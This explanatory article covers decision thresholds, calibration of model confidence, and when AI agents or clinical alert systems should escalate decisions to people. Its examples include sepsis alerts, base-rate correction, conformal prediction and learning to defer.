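Repeated scoring also gives a healthy patient more chances to set off a false alarm. If scores were independent and each had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a patient scored 96 times in a day would have a 9% chance of at least one false alarm. But successive scores are far from independent, because they use much of the same information. At Michigan, about 4% of the scores of patients who never developed sepsis were above the threshold, and the median patient had 93 scores. Independent scores would have flagged nearly all of these patients, but the model flagged only 17%, so a small group of patients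 set off alarms repeatedly.

The four-hour figure is harsh, because an alert five hours before sepsis counts as false even though it could be useful. The predictive value was 3% to 5% over 12 hours and 13% to 26% over the whole stay. The relevant figure depends on how staff respond to an alert. A hospital that uses alerts to put patients on a watchlist can use the whole-stay figure, but one that sends a nurse to the bedside each time needs the figure for individual alerts. If 4% of alerts are true and each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend about two hours on checks for every true alert.

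Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated Epic's model without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They counted results both by stay and by prediction over the next eight hours. With a threshold of 25, the predictive value was 14.5% by stay and 4% by prediction. The AUC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction.

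Counting by hospital stay arguably makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, that method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so false alarms earlier in the stay aren't counted. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, with a median stay of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which leaves less time for false alarms.

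Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but that most of the remaining ones would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that with eight hours of muting, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

One explanation for missed sepsis cases is that patients who later develop sepsis are especially likely to set off a false alarm early on, after which the system mutes further alerts. Imagine a patient who arrives at 8:00 with a fever and sets off an alert at 8:15. A nurse checks and finds no sepsis, and the system mutes alerts until 16:15. At 14:00 the patient's blood pressure drops and the score jumps from 26 to 70, but no alarm sounds because alerts are still muted.

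This result comes from a simulation with an untuned model at one hospital group, so muting may do less harm elsewhere. It is still a good reason to test a muting rule on data from past patients before using it. A safer rule might mute repeat alarms while the score stays similar but allow a new alarm if it rises a lot.

Sepsis alerts may be useful even when their predictive values are low. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems. In a study of the TREWS alert system, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. But patients weren't randomly assigned to a fast or slow response, so part of the gap may reflect how ill they were or how busy the staff were. Any lasting benefit also depends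 on staff continuing to respond after many false alarms.

### When the base rate changes

Base rates can also change over time at a single site. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the problem was widespread. It compared alerts three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts three weeks after. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

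The study didn't measure how many alerts were true, and the increase in alerts has two possible explanations with different remedies. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. If more of them really had sepsis, a larger share of the alerts may have been true. But COVID-19 may also have made patients without bacterial sepsis look as if they had it. In that case the false-alarm rate went up, and adjusting the base rate would not have fixed it.

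For the simpler case, in which only the base rate changes, there is an exact correction:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose developers train a model on data where the event occurs in 1 case in 10, and a customer uses it where the event occurs in 1 in 100. The prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the customer should divide the model's odds by 11. A score of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes 1 to 11, or about 8%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold from the worked example. A score of 30% becomes 3.8%, so the system should no longer act on it. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives a general version of this correction for more than two outcomes.

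Many models need their scores corrected for the base rate even before they are moved to a new setting. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that developers often include extra examples of a rare condition in the training data, which makes the model overestimate how common it is. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) found large overestimates at a new hospital from a model that detects heart problems in electrocardiograms. It gave patients an average probability of 39% for fluid around the heart, which only 0.6% of them had. The model also overestimated on its developers' own test data, so the new hospital was not the cause. A correction that used only the published base rates from the training data removed most of the error. With a base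 rate of about 1.3%, for example, it turns a score of 39% into 0.8%.

The correction assumes that real events have the same distribution of scores in both places, and that harmless cases do too. This assumption failed badly at the Boston hospitals. Patients over 69 had sepsis ten times as often as those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), so by Bayes' rule the predictive value should have been much higher for the older group if nothing else differed, but it was lower (14% against 23%). The false-alarm rate was 32% for the older patients and 0.8% for the younger ones, probably because older people without sepsis often have other illnesses that raise their scores.

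Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, tested the base-rate correction on data from five countries. The share of patients with dengue fever ranged from 16% to 61% across the studies. They trained a model on each dataset and applied it to the others. The correction brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies in 20 of 28 comparisons. Some datasets covered only children and others only adults, and matching the age ranges made the models better at distinguishing patients with dengue from those without it, which a base-rate correction can't do.

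The correction also can't repair a poor score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that it leaves any error in the original log odds unchanged. If the model's odds were double the correct value before the correction, they still will be afterwards.

The new base rate may be unknown. Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate it from new cases whose outcomes nobody has checked. A common approach starts with the old base rate, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the new base rate, and repeats until the figure stops changing. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the estimates got worse as the model's probabilities became less accurate, but they remained much closer to the truth than the old base rate was. The method also can't correct a probability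 of zero, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

A hospital can avoid relying on these assumptions by validating the system locally. It first runs the system silently, as the Boston hospitals did, and compares the scores with what happens to patients. The alerts are hidden from doctors because the usual definition of sepsis includes doctors ordering antibiotics and laboratory cultures. A visible alert can prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct.

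Staff can estimate the predictive value quickly by reviewing a few hundred alerts. Measuring the hit rate takes longer because it requires real events. At a base rate of 3%, a hospital needs about 3,300 stays to collect 100 sepsis cases, and a measured hit rate of 60% would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. For an event that occurs once in 1,000 records, the same precision requires about 100,000 records, and the base rate may have changed again by the time they are collected. Teams that can't wait that long can track the number of alerts per patient each week, which would have revealed the 2020 surge within days, and review a sample of cases when that number changes to find out why.

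## Whether the system's confidence can be trusted

The expected-cost rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it picks the right action only if events scored at 95% happen about 95% of the time. They may not if the base rate has changed. Scores can also be wrong on cases like those in the training data, and language models often overstate their chance of being right by 10 percentage points or more.

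### How overconfidence moves the threshold

Suppose an AI agent decides on refunds, and a wrong decision costs 10 times as much as asking a reviewer, who is always right (the figures are invented). If p is the probability that the agent is right, acting alone has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p) and asking costs 1, so the escalation threshold should be 90%. Now take 1,000 refunds that the agent scores at 95% but gets right only 85% of the time. Because 95% is above the threshold, the agent handles all of them alone. The expected cost based on its scores is 500, but the actual cost is 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would have cost to ask about every refund.

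Overconfidence effectively lowers the threshold. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, but an agent that is right 85% of the time has odds of about 5.7 to 1, so the score overstates the odds by a factor of 3.4. If that factor is the same at every score, a threshold of 90% lets the agent act whenever its real chance of being right is above 73%. A true threshold of 73% would make sense if a mistake were 3.7 times as bad as asking, rather than 10 times. To get a true 90%, the designer would have to set the threshold at about 97%.

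Gaps this large occur in recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all 123 of its answers had at least 90% confidence, so a 90% threshold would have stopped none of the 21 wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition. Answers in its top confidence band had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so OpenAI's model may be less overconfident than these figures suggest.

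The same model can be well calibrated on another task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Confidence scores can also be too low, which wastes reviewers' time. In *EarthRecord* (2026), on questions about satellite images that Claude Opus 5.5 could answer by computing from recorded data, its average confidence was 71% and its accuracy was 94%. If it had escalated every answer below 90% confidence, it would probably have escalated most of them. Developers therefore need to measure calibration on the task the system will do.

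### Measuring calibration

The usual method is to group cases by score and compare each group's average score with the share that turned out as predicted. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical one. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's lie below it.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this for open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, stated a probability for each, and then tried to solve them. The table covers the 87 problems that were clearly worded and still open.

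| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of problems in each row. Here it is 51 percentage points. The stated chances add up to about 54 solved problems, but the model solved 9.

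Yet the scores ranked the problems usefully, with an AUC of 0.71 (guessing would give 0.5). The model solved 24% of the problems it had scored at 75% or more, and 7% of the others. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. A mathematician could still reasonably use such scores to decide which problems to try first, but they are not suitable for direct comparison with a cost-based threshold.

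A system that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80% has no calibration error, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 four-choice questions. Scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

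### Rescaling on held-out cases

Developers can repair calibration without retraining the system. They collect cases that they didn't use for training, find out what happened in each, and fit a curve from the original scores to the observed frequencies. One common method, Platt scaling, uses

corrected log odds = a × original log odds + b

and chooses a and b to fit the held-out outcomes. Another, isotonic regression, fits a series of rising steps. Either could learn that the refund agent's 95% means 85%, after which the 90% threshold would work as intended.

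Improving the calibration of a system's confidence can take only a few labelled cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer 300 questions by searching articles, and asked it at every step how likely its final answer was to be right. Rescaling these estimates with 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three quarters of the time, and 200 runs improved it almost always.

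Rescaling doesn't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it keeps cases in the same order. In a second experiment by Lin and colleagues, a small Llama model did simulated household tasks, and its forecasts of success were higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. Rescaling reduced the calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly every case the same low probability. Judged by calibration error alone, it would have looked like the best of the four methods tested.

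### What an average can hide

A system's confidence can be accurate on average but much too high for some kinds of cases. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. If 900 of the cases are routine and it gets 99% of those right, it gets only 59% of the other 100 right. With an action threshold of 90%, it would still act alone on all 1,000.

A model's confidence can be less reliable in some languages than in others. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUC of the models' confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap may be partly because the questions were harder for the models in those languages, but the data can't show how much this contributed. Whatever the cause, the models' confidence is a worse guide to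 when to escalate in those languages.

A system can also be underconfident at one point in a task and overconfident at another. In the article-search experiment, the agent's forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Averaged over all steps, the calibration error was 12.5 points. Rescaling all the steps together reduced that average to 2.8 points, but the agent remained almost as overconfident late in the run, when it was about to commit to an answer.

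The reliability of a model's confidence can also vary across the score range. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 had an average error of 0.12 on tasks that involved filling gaps in proofs, but the error was under 0.01 at the highest confidence level and 0.5 at another. A strict threshold might therefore work well with this model and a moderate one badly. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found the opposite problem when GPT-6 Luna judged whether texts contained made-up claims. For one kind of error, the model was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

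Developers should check calibration near the threshold they intend to use, and separately for each group that matters. Splitting the data into groups leaves fewer cases in each and makes the estimates noisier, so it helps to choose the groups in advance.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as a confidence score. This works less well for longer answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and the probability is split between them. Developers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "True" as the score. Many commercial models don't give users these probabilities.

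Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is simpler. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute, but the number may carry little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that their token probabilities are considerably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models can do better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on web research and found that confidence stated at the end of the task outperformed every measure based on token probabilities, with an average AUC of 0.85.

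Developers can also run the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. More refined versions group the answers by meaning first. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it in all ten. Repeating an action can also do harm, for example if an agent sends the same email ten times.

The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier that developers train to predict errors from the model's internal activations. A probe uses little enough compute to run at every step, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found none that tested whether probes trained on factual questions can also predict wrong actions in long tasks. This would be worth testing because there is evidence that a model's internal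 signals about its accuracy differ from the confidence it states.

Whatever the source of the confidence estimate, software outside the model should apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested a set of small open models with the threshold written into the prompt. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. In an earlier study, four larger frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

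### A warning has to come early enough

Some of an agent's errors can't be undone, such as emailing a customer's records to the wrong person. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that a warning must come while recovery is still possible, and their experiment with household tasks shows how hard this is. Agents had up to 50 steps for each task. In runs where an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B made errors, the first came about a third of the way through, and its confidence in that action averaged 86%. The agent later regained the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but completed the task in only 10% because it had used too many steps.

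The agent's forecasts of success were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. Counting the steps taken so far gave 0.76, since longer runs tend to fail. On the article-search questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than the older open model (72% against 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large, and it was overconfident at every step.

Agents doing web research show a similar pattern. Li, Yu and colleagues found that halfway through a task, no measure of confidence had an average AUC above 0.60. Their explanation is that early confidence often refers to a line of search that the agent later abandons. They recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting if its final confidence is low. That is sensible for a research report, where a bad draft wastes only time and computing power, but it doesn't help with an action that nobody can undo.

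Even a good failure detector may not show when to intervene. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) interrupted 1,864 agent runs at every possible step with four kinds of help and recorded the outcomes. Uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well (AUC up to 0.73), but the most uncertain steps were rarely those where help was most useful. Interrupting runs that would have succeeded made their results worse. A monitor trained on the recorded outcomes, with a limit on how many successful runs it could disturb, raised average scores by 7.8 percentage points.

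### Acting only on the surest cases

In selective prediction, a system answers the cases it is most confident about and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk–coverage curve, developers sort labelled cases from most to least confident and calculate the risk at each cut-off.

The results in Sánchez give a rough curve for Fable 5. The table uses 118 answers from the harder condition, in which the relevant documents were mixed with many others.

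| Answer if confidence is at least | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 11% |
| 80% | 91% | 17% |
| 60% | 95% | 16% |
| 0% | 100% | 19% |

A firm that could accept 12% of answers being wrong could let the model answer about two thirds of the questions and send the rest to a reviewer. With a 90% confidence cut-off, GPT-5.6-sol still answered 96% of the questions and got 19% of those answers wrong, so abstaining at that level gained little.

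The curve also shows the practical effect of poor confidence estimates. Grimbly measured what share of the questions in the African languages each model could answer without exceeding its English error rate. The average was 7.6%, and rescaling did not raise it. This figure is optimistic because it uses the cut-off that worked best in hindsight. Developers should choose the cut-off on one set of cases and measure the risk on another.

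### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the true answer. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model being calibrated. For example, the designers of car software that identifies objects on the road might want the set to contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

1. They collect 99 labelled scenes that they didn't use for training.
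2. For each scene, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the true label. A high number means that the truth came as a surprise.
3. They sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (The general rule is to multiply the number of scenes plus one by 90%, and round up.) Say it is 0.8.
4. For a new scene, the set includes every label with a surprise of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%.

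If the software gives a dark shape a 55% chance of being a person, 35% of being a steel plate and 10% of being a plastic bag, the set is "person or steel plate". A system can act alone when the set contains one label, and ask for help or take a cautious action when it contains several.

The guarantee holds if the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its surprise is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is overconfident, though its sets may be larger.

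However, the 90% is an average over all scenes, and it may not hold for those where the system acts alone. If half the sets contain a single label, all the errors could fall in that half, which would make 20% of the decisions the system takes alone wrong.

The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the calibration set. Suppose the designers collected all 99 scenes in daylight, and at night the surprise exceeds the cut-off in 30% of scenes instead of 10%. The sets then contain the truth only 70% of the time, and nothing in the output shows this. Agents are inherently prone to this problem because each step depends on what the agent did before. Errors can also add up across steps, so a 1% allowance at each of 20 steps permits a failure rate of up to 20% for the whole run.

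Statisticians can reweight the calibration cases if they know how the new cases differ, or adjust the cut-off as outcomes come in. They can do neither for an emergency brake in its first snowfall, because they don't yet know how the new cases differ and have no outcomes from them.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Rescaling has the same weakness as conformal prediction, since it also learns from past cases. Moon rescaled the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, this did worse than telling the models that they could abstain. Both sets contain short factual questions in English, so a bigger change, such as a new hospital or a new type of sensor, could easily cause a larger error.

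Models recognize some questions they can't answer. ConfidenceBench includes questions such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day, and the better models usually gave their answers a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing right. But a model can't detect every problem from its own probabilities. If a database returns last month's prices, for example, those probabilities may look normal.

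A separate check on the inputs is therefore useful. It can escalate any case the calibration set didn't cover, such as a new language, a missing sensor or an out-of-date record, regardless of the confidence score.

### Auditing the cases nobody looks at

After deployment, people investigate alarms but seldom check cases that scored below the action threshold, so misses go uncounted unless they cause visible harm. When a system escalates cases to a person if its confidence falls below a threshold, the cases people seldom check are those above it, where the system was confident enough to act alone.

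Suppose a fraud detector scores 100,000 payments a month and flags 2,000, of which reviewers confirm 600 as fraudulent. If nobody checks the other 98,000, the detector appears to have missed nothing. If reviewers examine a random sample of 1,000 unflagged payments and find 4 frauds, that suggests the detector missed about 390 frauds in all and caught roughly 60%.

With only 4 frauds in the sample, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 1,000 misses, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 37% to 85%. A sample of 10,000 with 40 frauds would narrow the range to between 53% and 68%.

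Finding no misses in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n cases contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged cases is a miss, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 and find none. When Sánchez checked the automatic grader, human review confirmed all 25 of the sampled answers that the grader had passed, but the true error rate could still have been as high as about 13%.

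Auditors can save effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. They might check 1 in 10 of those cases and 1 in 100 of the rest, then count each miss as 10 or 100 respectively. They shouldn't skip the lowest scores, because an unfamiliar input can make a real event look harmless. Reviewers should judge each case without seeing its score, because knowing that the score is low could lead them to assume nothing is wrong.

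## When to hand a decision to a person

Handing a case to a person can prevent an error, but it takes that person's time. Researchers in pattern recognition faced this trade-off early, when they built machines to read printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a system that may decline to answer, an ability now called the reject option.

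### Two cut-offs and three zones

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule for a choice between two answers. The system finds the more likely answer and rejects the case if its probability is below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Raising the threshold gives more rejections and fewer errors.

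*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the same rule using two cut-offs on the probability of the event. If rejecting a case (handing it to a person) is 0.2 times as bad as an error, the system holds back below 20%, acts above 80%, and rejects in between. If rejecting is at least half as bad as an error, the middle zone disappears, because a coin toss would be no worse on average.

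Suppose that a reviewer decides every rejected case and always gets it right, so that the cost of a rejection is the cost of asking. If the two errors have different costs, the cut-offs are no longer symmetrical. If p is the probability of the event, asking has a lower expected cost than either acting or holding back when

cost of asking / C_miss < p < 1 − cost of asking / C_FA

In the earlier worked example, the base rate was 1%, d′ was 2, and the loss from a miss was 20 times the loss from a false alarm. If the system can also ask a reviewer, at a fifth of the loss from a false alarm, the cut-offs are 1% (0.2/20) and 80% (1 − 0.2/1). The table shows what happens to 10,000 cases.

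| Zone | Probability of a real event | Cases | Real events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | below 1% | 8,345 | 16 |
| Ask | 1% to 80% | 1,652 | 82 |
| Act | above 80% | 3 | 2 |

The total cost falls from 1,197 to about 650, and misses fall from 42 to 16. But the system now acts alone in only three cases, because evidence this weak rarely raises the probability of a rare event to 80%. It mainly selects the sixth of cases that a person should review.

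Breast screening provides data on a pair of cut-offs. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used past examinations from Norway, each of which two radiologists had read independently. The 70% of examinations that the AI system scored as least likely to show cancer contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers the radiologists had found. If nobody had read those examinations, the programme would have missed roughly one of these cancers per 6,700 examinations. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time saved.

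The 3% of examinations that the system scored as most suspicious included 81.5% of the cancers found at screening. They also included 19% of the 1,812 cancers found between screenings, and doctors might have caught some of these earlier by following up the high scores. Only about one in six of these examinations was followed by a cancer diagnosis, so a score in this range could justify calling a woman back for more tests but not starting treatment.

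### The escalation threshold

Many AI agents choose an answer first and then decide whether to act on it. If p is now the probability that the answer is right, the reasoning that gave the refund agent a threshold of 90% works for any costs. With a perfect reviewer, an agent should escalate when

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of error)

If an AI system's probabilities are accurate, it minimizes expected cost by handing a decision to a person whenever its probability of being correct is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold does this. If an error costs 100 and a question costs 5, the threshold is 0.95.

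Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability q, asking costs the price of the question plus (1 − q) × the cost of an error. The agent should then escalate when

p < q − (cost of asking / cost of error)

With the same costs and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.85. An agent that is 88% likely to be right has an expected cost of 12 if it acts alone. It should ask a perfect reviewer, at a cost of 5, but not the 90% reviewer, at an expected cost of 5 + 10 = 15, even though that reviewer is slightly more accurate than the agent.

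*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. If the small model is partway through a job, the threshold should also account for the cost of finishing, because handing over now saves that money. The amount to add is the cost of finishing divided by the cost of an error. In the example, if finishing would cost another 10, the threshold rises from 0.85 to 0.95.

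Designers should measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases that the system escalates. These tend to be hard, so a reviewer who is right 97% of the time overall might be right only 85% of the time on them. Accuracy also falls if reviewers stop paying attention. When deciding whether the system should ask a reviewer, designers should consider the interruption and the delay as well as the time spent answering.

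Chow's rule also needs calibrated probabilities, because overconfidence lowers the effective threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

### Sending the cases that the person does better

Using a single value of q means assuming that the reviewer is equally accurate on all cases. Suppose a clinic receives 100 scans of rare tumours and 100 of common ones. On the rare tumours, the model is right 70% of the time and the doctor 65%. On the common ones, the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 99%. If the model escalates the scans it is least sure of, the doctor gets the rare tumours, and together they get 155 of the 200 right, fewer than the 160 the model would get alone. If the doctor gets the common tumours instead,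 they get 169 right.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer, which trains a system to account for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Ordinary rejection would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide. They prove that ordinary rejection is a special case of learning to defer, in which the reviewer's expected error is the same for every input.

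According to Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), when all errors are equally bad and asking has no downside, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on the case. If asking has a downside, the formula with q still works, as long as q is the reviewer's accuracy on that kind of case. With the earlier figures, the threshold would be 0.60 for the rare tumours, so the model keeps them at 70%, and 0.94 for the common ones, so it escalates them at 90%.

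A simple way to build such a system is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the expert will be right, then compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this can waste the first model's capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only draw straight-line boundaries. A model trained on both groups fits neither well. If developers train the model and the deferral rule together, the model can specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

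Deferral can also make decisions more or less fair. If a reviewer is biased against some group, escalating cases from that group exposes more people to the bias, so Madras and colleagues suggest deferring those cases less often. Two cut-offs on the model's score can't do this because the score doesn't show which group a case belongs to or how well the reviewer handles such cases, so the deferral rule has to use the details of the case.

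Deciding when to hand a decision to a person requires data on how well that person performs. Developers need cases with known answers that both the person and the model have judged. These data become harder to collect after deployment, because the reviewer sees only the cases the system escalates. If the reviewer gets better at a kind of case that the model normally decides, nobody will find out unless the system sometimes escalates one anyway.

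### Tests with real radiologists

Most research on learning to defer uses simulated people. Madras and colleagues, for example, trained a second classifier to stand in for the human decision-maker. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports the first evaluation on medical images with annotations from real readers. It uses 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help, and covers 14 possible findings on each.

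The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached only 92.0%. When the system could also send a case to a radiologist along with the AI's opinion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and people read 38% of the cases.

The best version used only the type of finding in question, not the image, so its gain came from learning whether radiologists or the AI did better on each type. For example, unaided radiologists did much worse than the AI on fractures and enlarged hearts. A hospital could put a rule like that in a short table.

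However, different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their readings into one composite reader, who may not resemble any doctor on duty. The 97.5% also comes from the best of many versions tried on a small dataset. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the radiologists, scoring 95.0% and 95.3%, and the option of AI guidance raised these scores to 98.8% and 96.9%. The tests on those two datasets used real human readings but simulated the AI's answers and its effect on the readers.

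Other medical results suggest that people and models have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring of the liver. A system that chose between them cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which teams of people and AI did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Teams did better than both the person alone and the AI alone less often than researchers had expected.

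Learned deferral may not be worth the trouble if the cases or the reviewers change often. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared it with deferring on the model's uncertainty alone, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, and found the simpler approach promising. A team with little data on its reviewers could start with uncertainty and add corrections for the kinds of cases that reviewers turn out to handle poorly.

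### How language models decide when to ask

Many AI agents have no explicit escalation threshold. The language model decides whether to ask a person, so its developers need to measure the threshold it applies in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight models from four families, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

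DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave each model a case and a sentence stating how accurate a simple prediction would be, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. They varied the stated accuracy, fitted a line to the escalation rates, and took the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. A higher threshold therefore means more escalation.

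The last column of the table applies the escalation formula in reverse. It assumes that each threshold is right and the reviewer is perfect, and gives the number of questions that would be as bad as one error.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 questions |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 questions |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 questions |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 questions |
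| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 questions |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 questions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none fits |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above half even for answers that are certain to be right, which no ratio of costs would justify. Size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore get far more or far fewer escalations without changing its instructions. These models are small or older, so newer ones may behave differently, which is also a reason to repeat the measurement with each new model.

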